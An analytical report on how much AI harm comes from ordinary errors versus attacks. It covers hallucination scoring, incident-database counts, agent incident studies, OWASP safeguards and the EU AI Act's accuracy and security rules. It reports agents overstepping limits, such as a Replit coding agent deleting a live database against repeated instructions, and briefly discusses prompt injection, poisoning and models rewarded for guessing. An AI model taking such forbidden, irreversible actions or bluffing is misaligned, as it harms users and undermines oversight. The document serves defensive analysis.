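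A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so developers who want high scores will tend to produce models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a required confidence level, t, in each test and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is 30% sure would expect 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points from guessing, so it does better by declining, which scores zero. The lender's threshold follows the same logic, because one default cancels out the profit on several repaid loans, just as one wrong answer here cancels out three right ones.

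In September 2025 OpenAI, where Kalai works, compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of difficult factual questions with short answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, had a slightly higher accuracy rate but gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost a point, it would score −51 out of 100 and the newer model −4. The questions were hard, and OpenAI has since released better models, so we can't infer from these figures how often today's chatbots are wrong in ordinary use. But they do show that models with similar accuracy rates can have very different error rates when they are allowed to decline to answer.

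The mathematical argument covers models that answer from memory after the first stage of training. It doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable, because a finished system can look up facts or decline to answer. Declining can make a system less useful, though. A medical chatbot that answered "I don't know" to every question would never invent a treatment, but it would never help anyone. The argument about scoring is plausible but harder to test, because developers also train models in ways unrelated to these tests.

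A model that nobody has tampered with can still invent a court case when answering an honest question, so blocking attacks doesn't prevent such errors. If people publish the invented case, it can end up in a later model's training data. The OWASP AI Exchange lists this feedback loop among the causes of unwanted behaviour that don't involve an attacker.

### How recorded harm divides

The loan figures are invented, so they can't show how much real harm attackers cause. The best available evidence comes from studies of reported incidents. The largest of these studies draw on the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on press reports. By March 2026 the database held 1,366 separate incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

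Many of these incidents involve criminals who use AI to attack somebody else. A fraudster who clones a voice to deceive a victim's family may be using software that works perfectly, and making it more accurate or more secure would not prevent the fraud. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident overview* reports that about half of all incidents in the database were intentional, but not all of these were attacks on AI. An older version of the data, the repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, attributes 426 incidents to malicious actors, of which 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

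In some cases, AI is both the tool and the target of an attack. *When it comes to AI incidents* mentions a financial fraud in China in which criminals allegedly used AI face-swapping to get past facial recognition.

Some studies separate attacks on AI from other causes. Two of them, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) and *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), cover only AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as deleting files or making payments. The studies use different categories, so the rows of this table are only roughly comparable.

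| Source | Cases examined | Failures without an attack | Attacks on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann | 200 incidents chosen at random | 89 involved AI failures | Most recorded attacks were experiments |
| AI Incident Database | 988 incidents with automatic labels | 253 involved a lack of capability or robustness | At most about 76 |
| Wang and colleagues | 72 agent incidents with real harm | 62 | 10 |
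| Kumar and colleagues | 179 agent incidents with real harm | 87 | 92, possibly including attacks with AI |

AI failure was the most common cause in Hoffmann's sample. Her definition covers errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased outputs. Given the size of the sample, such failures probably account for between 38% and 51% of the incidents in the whole database. The other 111 incidents were not all attacks, since they include deepfakes, failures of human oversight and cases like the Starbucks schedules. One incident can have several causes.

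Most of the attacks she describes did no harm outside a test. Researchers showed, for example, that they could make Tesla's Autopilot steer into oncoming traffic. Real attackers were usually trying to bypass a chatbot's safeguards.

The figure of 76 for the AI Incident Database is the number of incidents labelled "privacy and security". It could be too high or too low as a count of attacks. The category includes leaks that involved no attacker, and the program that assigned the labels may have put some attacks in other categories. For example, an attack that makes a chatbot produce racist abuse could easily be labelled "toxic content".

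### Two counts of agent failures

The two studies of agents seem to disagree. Wang and colleagues found no attacker in 62 of 72 harmful incidents (86%) and only two cases of prompt injection. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, cases with and without an attacker are almost equally common. Among the registry's harmful incidents in which a generative AI agent itself took the action, attacks and attempted attacks outnumber accidental failures by 44 to 34.

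The most likely explanation is that the registry can include cases where people used an agent to attack others. Wang and colleagues excluded incidents in which the agent's owner was malicious. Their count is better for estimating how much harm would remain if nobody attacked AI agents, though it doesn't cover harm from other kinds of AI.

Its own weakness is that AI models assigned the labels. When another model labelled the 72 incidents without seeing the first labels, it agreed in 66 cases about whether there had been an attacker. Even if the first labels had missed an attacker in all six other cases, 56 of the 72 would still have had no attacker.

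The most common harm was data loss, in 32 of the 72 incidents. In July 2025, for instance, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the user had repeatedly told it not to change anything. In 23 incidents the agent acted on the wrong thing, such as a live database instead of a test copy. In another 21 it took a high-impact action that would normally have required human approval or been subject to a limit.

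Wang and colleagues also collected 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products, of which 88 involved an adversary and 76 were prompt injection. Prompt injection was rare in the recorded harm, although published demonstrations make it look like the main problem with agents.

### A search for real attacks

In *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, Tuovinen and Halunen looked for attacks on AI that had done real harm. In November 2023 they searched six databases, two of which covered cybersecurity in general. They included an incident only if there was a reliable report of it, someone had deliberately exploited a weakness, the weakness was in the AI part of the system, and the harm was demonstrable.

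Only six incidents met all four conditions. Another 27 met three fully and one partly, and eight more might have qualified but lacked detail. For comparison, the largest of the four AI incident databases had about 1,400 entries. The six were:

- users who provoked Microsoft's chatbot Tay into producing hate speech;
- people who used prompt injection to take control of a Twitter bot called remoteli.io;
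- people who made small changes to posts so that Facebook's filters missed false claims about COVID-19;
- users who uploaded many versions of a suicide video to get it past TikTok's filters;
- fraudsters who got past a Chinese tax system's facial recognition and made $77 million from false invoices;
- attackers who hid malicious code in a component used by PyTorch, a software library for building AI.

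In the first five cases, someone made an AI system produce a wrong output, so they fit OWASP's description of attacks as a threat to correctness. The PyTorch case is closer to an ordinary software attack, because the code could do harm without changing what any model predicted.

### Why the counts are uncertain

Journalists report what they expect people to read about, so the databases contain too many dramatic incidents and too few dull ones. Hoffmann describes a harm that would be easy to miss. After Chicago's police began using microphones and software to detect gunshots, officers responded to about 70 alerts a day and took longer to reach people who had called 911. It took a detailed evaluation to discover this, because no single late arrival would have shown that the gunshot detector was the cause.

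Organisations also fail to notice many of their own errors. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examined 36 documented failures of AI systems and found that 19 had set off no alert. People discovered those 19 through audits, manual reviews or complaints. The true share of silent failures may be higher, because undiscovered failures, such as the lender's 900 wrongful refusals, would not appear in any database.

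Successful attacks can be equally hard to see. If fraudsters alter 400 loan applications and then default, the lender's records will contain 400 bad loans that look like any others. The lender may blame its model or the economy for errors the fraudsters caused. Tuovinen and Halunen add that companies may conceal attacks to protect their reputations. They also note that the search terms they used may have missed some reports.

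Vague definitions add to the problem. One database that Tuovinen and Halunen searched listed a "vulnerability" in which ChatGPT failed to follow a user's instructions about which words to use, although it's hard to see how an attacker could exploit that. Kumar and colleagues warn that their counts depend on who publishes, and a single research website supplied the largest share of their records. They also acknowledge a conflict of interest, because their employer sells security products for agents.

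Because errors and attacks can both stay hidden, we can't tell which way the totals are biased. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats the databases as a rough lower limit on most kinds of harm. That is reasonable, but two lower limits don't give a reliable ratio. The counts are good evidence that a large part of the harm from AI involves no attacker, but poor evidence for any exact percentage.

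Trends are even harder to interpret. Recorded incidents rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited in *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026). More people were using AI and more journalists were writing about it, so the number would have risen even if the systems had become safer.

### Could attacks become the larger problem?

Past incidents may be a poor guide to future attacks, because attackers adapt and can reuse a successful method wherever it works. *When it comes to AI incidents* notes that the chance of a repeat depends on how easily other people can copy the method, how many know about it and how widely the vulnerable product is used. An attack that has happened once may therefore happen thousands of times after somebody publishes the instructions.

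Tuovinen and Halunen cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $10 trillion a year, and say that attacks on AI had not yet become an appreciable part of it when they wrote. Criminals may not have found a dependable way to make money from such attacks. If they do, the number of attacks could grow very quickly.

Counting incidents can also understate the harm from attacks, because a campaign with thousands of victims may count as one incident. Wang and colleagues' data include 10 incidents with an attacker and 62 without one. The 10 would have done more harm in total if their average harm was more than 6.2 times that of the other 62.

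Ordinary errors can spread as widely as attacks. The Equifax fault described earlier lowered more than 600,000 people's credit scores in about three weeks, and it would also count as one incident. Attacks differ mainly in that an attacker who finds one route blocked will look for another, whereas a corrected calculation stays correct until someone changes it.

Recent figures suggest that, as agents gain more power to act, accidents are currently increasing faster than attacks. Wang and colleagues collected 13 incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while those with an attacker rose from 50 to 59. These totals include demonstrations and developers' own tests as well as real harm.

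Existing defences may also be part of the reason there are few harmful attacks. The incident counts are therefore a reason to spend money on preventing ordinary errors, but they can't show that an organisation would be safe with less security.

### Which measures belong to security?

OWASP divides trustworthy AI into four responsibilities: responsible use, performance when nobody is attacking, impartiality when nobody is attacking, and security. The Starbucks schedules would fall under responsible use, and the 900 wrongful refusals mainly under performance. OWASP assigns some measures to one group of specialists. It expects security and engineering teams to share others, because those measures limit harm whatever caused the wrong output.

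| Measure | Main responsibility | Effect on attacks | Effect on ordinary errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Security | Makes it harder to alter data or models | Very little |
| Supply-chain checks | Security | Can reveal tampering with models, data or software from outside | Little, unless they also reveal poor-quality data |
| Representative data | Data and model engineering | Little against a deliberate search for weak spots | Reduces errors on cases that training data would otherwise lack |
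| Accuracy testing | Data and model engineering | Little, unless testers also simulate attacks | Finds errors before people rely on the system |
| Continuous validation | Both | Can reveal poisoning, but usually misses backdoors | Can reveal that a model is out of date |
| Monitoring | Both | Can reveal suspicious inputs or actions | Can reveal unusual cases and falling performance |
| Least privilege | Both | Limits what a manipulated model can do | Limits what a mistaken model can do |
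| Oversight | Both | Can stop a harmful action | Can stop a harmful action |

The boundary between accuracy and security is less clear when an AI system is a security device. If facial recognition on an office door admits a stranger who happens to resemble an employee, nobody has attacked the software, but the building is no longer secure. Improving the accuracy of such a system is therefore security work.

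Continuous validation means testing a model repeatedly, including while it is in use, on cases with known answers. A sudden fall in accuracy may have a malicious or an innocent cause. Returning to the previous version will solve the problem if somebody poisoned the latest one, but if the economy has changed, the previous version will probably be just as wrong. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends keeping the test cases separate from the training data, so that an attacker who alters one can't easily alter the other. Validation is also limited by the lender not knowing whether the people it refused would have repaid.

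Least privilege means giving a model only the access and powers its task requires. In one OWASP AI Exchange example, an assistant that summarises a user's email can read only that user's messages and can't send any. So it can't send a confidential file to a stranger, whether it misunderstands a request or obeys an instruction hidden in a message. An agent like Replit's couldn't delete a live database if it could access only a copy.

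This protection works against actions that the task doesn't need, but it is much weaker when the harmful action is part of the task. A model that decides on loans must be able to refuse them, so restricting its access to email and payments would prevent none of the 900 wrongful refusals. Representative data, better information about applicants and a more suitable threshold could prevent some of them.

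Oversight can come from people or automatic rules. A simple rule can keep a car's boot shut while the car is moving, even if the system infers that the driver has asked to open it. For human approval, the OWASP AI Exchange recommends letting an agent prepare an email or a payment but having a person send it. The person should see the exact item instead of the agent's summary, and the agent must not be able to change it afterwards. People who approve hundreds of harmless requests tend to stop reading them, so it helps to reserve approval for actions that are high-stakes or hard to undo. This reduces the problems with human review described earlier but does not remove them.

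A safeguard that reduces both attacks and model errors can fail to get funding because each team counts only its own benefits. Suppose that requiring a clerk to approve large payments would cost a company $60,000 a year and prevent $35,000 of losses from prompt injection and $45,000 from the model's own mistakes. The security and engineering teams would each reject it as too expensive, although it would save the company a net $20,000 a year.

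## What does European law require on accuracy and on security?

The EU's AI Act covers accuracy and security in a single article, so the company behind a high-risk AI system is responsible for both, however it divides the work internally. The full text, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, is five paragraphs long and sets no minimum accuracy rate. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, but the standard on accuracy is among the least advanced.

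### Which systems does Article 15 cover?

Article 15 applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some are stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education, law enforcement and credit. Others are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the rules also apply to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's outputs.

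Annex III lists credit scoring as a high-risk use of AI, and Nolte and colleagues use it as an example. But the annex exempts systems that detect financial fraud. A lender's credit-scoring model must therefore meet Article 15, while a separate program that flags suspicious applications need not, although a false alarm from it could also lead the lender to refuse an honest applicant.

Article 15 mostly doesn't cover AI in cars or general-purpose language models, which cause many of the errors described earlier. Cars belong to a group of products to which most of the Act's high-risk rules don't apply directly, and EU lawmakers are meant to build similar requirements into the vehicle rules instead. An amendment in July 2026 moved machinery into the same group. General-purpose language models have their own chapter, which requires developers of the most capable models to give them adequate cybersecurity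 but contains no matching duty on accuracy. A chatbot that invents a court case falls under Article 15 only if somebody supplies it for a high-risk use.

### The five paragraphs

Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Consistent performance may be the harder requirement to meet. In the earlier example, rising unemployment made a loan model's 5% risk estimates wrong although nobody had changed the model. A provider that sold such a model and never checked it again would find it hard to argue that the model had performed consistently.

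Paragraph 2 requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. It doesn't mention cybersecurity, and the Act doesn't explain why. This may be because failing to find an attack is only weak evidence that a system is secure.

Paragraph 3 requires the provider to state the system's levels of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for use. The instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, not to the people the system assesses. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change these levels.

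Paragraph 4 covers resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or in its surroundings. It suggests backup and fail-safe plans, such as having a clerk take over when a model is unavailable. It also covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs shape the data it later learns from. For example, a lender that refuses all self-employed applicants never learns that they would repay. The rule on feedback loops applies only to systems that "continue to learn" after release, and it is unclear whether that includes a model that engineers retrain once a year.

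Paragraph 5 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to change its use, outputs or performance. It lists data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". Confidentiality attacks can succeed without making any output wrong, so the paragraph covers more than threats to accuracy. It also seems to miss some of those threats. A lender's own employee who tampers with the training data is hardly a third party, and an applicant who lies about their income may not be exploiting a vulnerability in the system. Courts may have to decide whether the paragraph covers such cases.

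### What would the provider of a loan model have to do?

The Act places most duties on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. A bank that builds and uses its own loan model is both provider and deployer.

Before release, the provider must test the model against metrics and thresholds that it has set in advance. The Act leaves the choice of metric to the provider, and the choice makes a great difference. In the example of 10,000 applicants, all of these figures describe the same decisions:

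| Metric | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of approved borrowers who repay | 96% |
| Share of good borrowers approved | 90% |
| Accuracy rate | 88% |
| Share of defaulters refused | 70% |
| Share of refusals that were right | 44% |

The figure that makes the model look best is also the easiest to measure, because a lender's records show repayments only for the people it approved. A provider that tested its model only on those records could truthfully declare 96%, which leaves out every wrongful refusal. The other four figures also require evidence about refused applicants.

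The provider must also prepare technical documentation for the authorities. Nolte and colleagues note that it must give accuracy for specific groups as well as overall. In the earlier example of two groups judged by one perfectly calibrated model, the accuracy rate is 79% for group A and 54% for group B, because the lender refuses many more people in group B who would have repaid. But if the provider chose calibration as its metric, reporting by group would not reveal this difference, because the model is perfectly calibrated for both groups.

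For paragraph 4, a sensible provider would test how the model handles missing fields, duplicate debts and dates in the wrong format, and repeat the tests on data from a recession. Comparing new scores with the previous day's might have caught the Equifax fault, which lowered many scores at once. For paragraph 5, testers would search for small changes to an application that turn a refusal into an approval, and look for signs that somebody had altered the training records. They would first have to decide which fields an attacker could plausibly change, because Article 15 doesn't set such limits.

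For credit scoring, the provider assesses its own compliance, and no outside body has to confirm the results before the model goes on sale. The authorities can check compliance afterwards.

### Accidents and attacks

Nolte and colleagues conclude that Article 15 sorts failures by cause. Robustness, in paragraph 4, covers accidental causes, and cybersecurity, in paragraph 5, covers deliberate ones. OWASP makes a similar division but uses different terms. The Act treats what OWASP and most researchers call adversarial robustness as part of cybersecurity.

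Which paragraph applies depends on intent, which the provider often can't observe. For example, the traffic camera's misreading of a shirt falls under paragraph 4 if it was accidental, and under paragraph 5 if someone printed another driver's number on the shirt to get that driver fined.

The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 counts any event that could disrupt a computer system as a cyber threat, including floods and engineers' mistakes as well as attacks. Nolte and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the narrower meaning in the AI Act. This matters in practice because a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act can count as evidence that a system meets the security requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The certifier and the provider could then be using the same term for different sets of risks.

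The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282 (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026), uses both meanings. It follows the AI Act in defining cybersecurity for AI systems as resilience against malicious third parties. But it defines a cybersecurity incident as any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system, with no mention of an attacker. A clerk who accidentally deleted half the training data would have caused an incident under the second definition.

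The Act does not define accuracy, which is awkward because engineers usually measure robustness by how accurate a system remains under difficult conditions. Suppose one loan model is right 95% of the time on complete applications and 85% of the time when some fields are missing, while another is right 80% of the time on both. The first is plainly the better model to use, but the second is more robust if robustness means stability rather than accuracy under difficult conditions. Both readings fit the wording of Article 15. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that the question has no general answer, because robustness depends on which aspect of a system's performance should stay stable, which disturbances it must withstand, and where people use it.

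### Is the law stricter about accidents than about attacks?

Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, while paragraph 5 requires them only to be "resilient" to attack, with solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Nolte and colleagues read the first wording as stricter and suggest that providers have more control over accidents than over attackers.

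That is convincing for faults in the provider's own software. A provider can test its code and correct its records, and the code won't adapt to get around the fixes. It is less convincing for the outside world, which paragraph 4 also covers. A provider can't control the unemployment rate or the weather, but it can limit how many queries a stranger sends to its model and decide who may edit the training data.

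A better reason for the softer wording may be that no provider could make a system "as resilient as possible" to attacks, because it can always search again for weaknesses or add another defence. Some defences also reduce accuracy on ordinary cases, as they usually do for image classifiers, so a duty to resist attack as far as possible could require a provider to sell a model that makes more mistakes overall. Under the "appropriate" standard, a provider can stop when further protection would do more harm than good.

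The wording can also be read the other way. "As possible" may excuse a provider that has done everything feasible, even if its system still fails, whereas "shall be resilient" has no such limit. In any case, paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of all three qualities. Until a court rules on the point, a provider would be unwise to spend less on security because of the difference in wording.

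### When do the duties begin?

None of these duties applies yet. Those for stand-alone systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Cooley gives 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. The main reason for the delay was that the standards companies would use to prove compliance weren't ready.

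According to Cooley, a provider that lawfully sold a type of system before the relevant date can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays materially the same. A loan model built in 2026 will probably need retraining by 2029, but its provider might let it grow less accurate for fear that retraining would count as a significant change and end the exemption. Guidance that routine retraining does not count would remove that fear, but it would also let some models stay outside the rules indefinitely.

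### What happened to the standard on accuracy?

The Act doesn't require companies to follow technical standards. But once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows it has a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities have to show that the system breaks the law. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies for ten sets of standards, including separate ones for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

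The standards bodies at first combined accuracy and robustness in one document, prEN 18229-2, the second part of their trustworthiness framework. In February 2026 the working group had a final version almost ready to send to the Commission, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), a bulletin that the European Trade Union Confederation helps to publish. By July, Part 2 was titled "Transparency", according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. The sheet places it between parts on logging and human oversight, and lists no part on accuracy or robustness.

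Accuracy and robustness became separate new projects on 4 August 2026. CEN/CENELEC have made accuracy Part 4 of the framework (prEN 18229-4) and robustness Part 5. The Commission's original list also separated the two. The drafters can presumably reuse much of the earlier combined text.

The change of number has left some confusing records. One entry in the German standards catalogue still titles Part 2 "Accuracy and robustness", but in the same entry CEN/CENELEC describe its contents as requirements for transparency. AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, offers a non-binding guide to robustness for companies that don't want to wait for the standards. The guide predates the July amendment and names prEN 18229-2 as a key reference on accuracy and robustness, so a reader who follows it today could end up with the wrong document.

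Portail Qualité lists three narrower documents that also deal with accuracy: prEN 18281 on computer vision, ISO/IEC 23282 on language processing, and ISO/IEC 4213 on measuring performance in tasks such as classification and regression. All three were still in development in July. ISO/IEC 4213 fits a loan model best, because the model classifies applicants as likely to repay or likely to default. Separate drafts cover bias (prEN 18283) and data quality (prEN 18284), which also affect accuracy.

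The cybersecurity draft is further ahead and went to public enquiry in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC arrange its measures by type of attack and then by the five verbs in paragraph 5: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. A provider has to work through all five for each of poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. "Control" here means limiting the consequences of an attack, so the draft doesn't assume that prevention will work. It also requires testers to state how much they assume an attacker knows about the system, and to set criteria for an acceptable result. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify the choice in its documentation.

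The draft supports only paragraph 5 of Article 15, and it expressly does not guarantee protection against every attack. Following every clause would do nothing to show that a provider's model is accurate when nobody is attacking it.

It is uncertain whether the accuracy standard will be ready in time. The first standard written for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, took about five months to approve after its public enquiry. The enquiry closed at the end of January 2026 without enough votes in favour and with 1,288 comments, as ETUC reported, and the standards bodies approved the standard in June, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Part 3 of the trustworthiness framework, on human oversight, had a two-month enquiry that ended on 7 October. If the accuracy part began a two-month enquiry in April 2027 and then took as long to approve as EN 18286,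 it would be finished in November, weeks before the duties begin. The Commission would still have to review it before listing it. In October CEN-CENELEC said the programme as a whole was in its "final stretch".

Even when finished, Part 4 will not be specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to settle whether 88% is good enough for a loan model. It can explain how to choose a metric, build a test set and report the uncertainty. *Lost in Vagueness* finds the same weakness in the planned work on robustness, which stays general although the Commission asked for a range of technical options suited to a system's purpose. The paper proposes adding layers of more specific standards below the general one. Those would help a lender more than another general definition, but somebody would have to write one for each use, and the general standards are already late.

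### How the American framework divides the same ground

The United States has no equivalent of Article 15. In January 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The first, "valid and reliable", is the foundation for the others. "Secure and resilient" is a separate characteristic, as are safety and the management of harmful bias.

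NIST agrees with OWASP and the EU that accuracy and security are different things, but it divides them differently. It groups robustness with accuracy, under "valid and reliable". It pairs resilience with security, and resilience includes recovery from unexpected events as well as attacks. If a loan model failed in a recession, NIST could therefore class the failure as a problem of robustness or of resilience, while under Article 15 it would be one of robustness. NIST also separates bias from accuracy, whereas OWASP counts impartiality as part of correctness.

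These differences matter less than they would in a statute, because the NIST framework is voluntary. A company can use its categories as a checklist without deciding which one a failure belongs to. Under EU law, the category determines which wording applies and which standard can support a presumption of conformity.

### What can a refused applicant learn from a declared accuracy rate?

Declared accuracy is most useful to the organisation that buys a system. A lender can compare two models if their providers used the same metric on similar applicants. It can also compare the declared figure with its own results. If a provider declares that 96% of approved borrowers repay and the lender finds that only 90% do, something has gone wrong. The cause could be a change in the economy, a software fault or an attack. A regulator could compare declared and actual results across many lenders.

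A refused applicant would learn much less from the figure, and Article 15 gives them no right to see it. In the example, the system was 88% accurate but only 44% of its refusals were right, so an applicant can't infer from the accuracy rate how likely their own refusal was to be right.

The accuracy rate that the provider declares may not describe the lender's decisions, because the lender can usually choose the threshold. Suppose the provider tested the model at the more lenient threshold in the earlier example, where it was 91% accurate and wrongly refused 300 people. If the lender then used the stricter threshold, the model would be 88% accurate and wrongly refuse 900. The instructions would still list 91%, and comparing the two accuracy rates would show only a three-point drop, although wrongful refusals had tripled. A provider could prevent this misunderstanding by declaring results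 at several thresholds.

A good declaration would describe the people the provider tested the model on. An applicant with one account on file might learn that the test covered only people with three or more, so the declared rate does not measure how well the model works for applicants with one. The applicant could then reasonably ask a human to look at the case again.

The most relevant number for refused applicants would be the share of them who would have repaid, but it would be the same for everyone the lender refused. An applicant who wants to overturn their own refusal still needs to know what was in their file and how the lender used it, and their right to ask comes mainly from data protection law.
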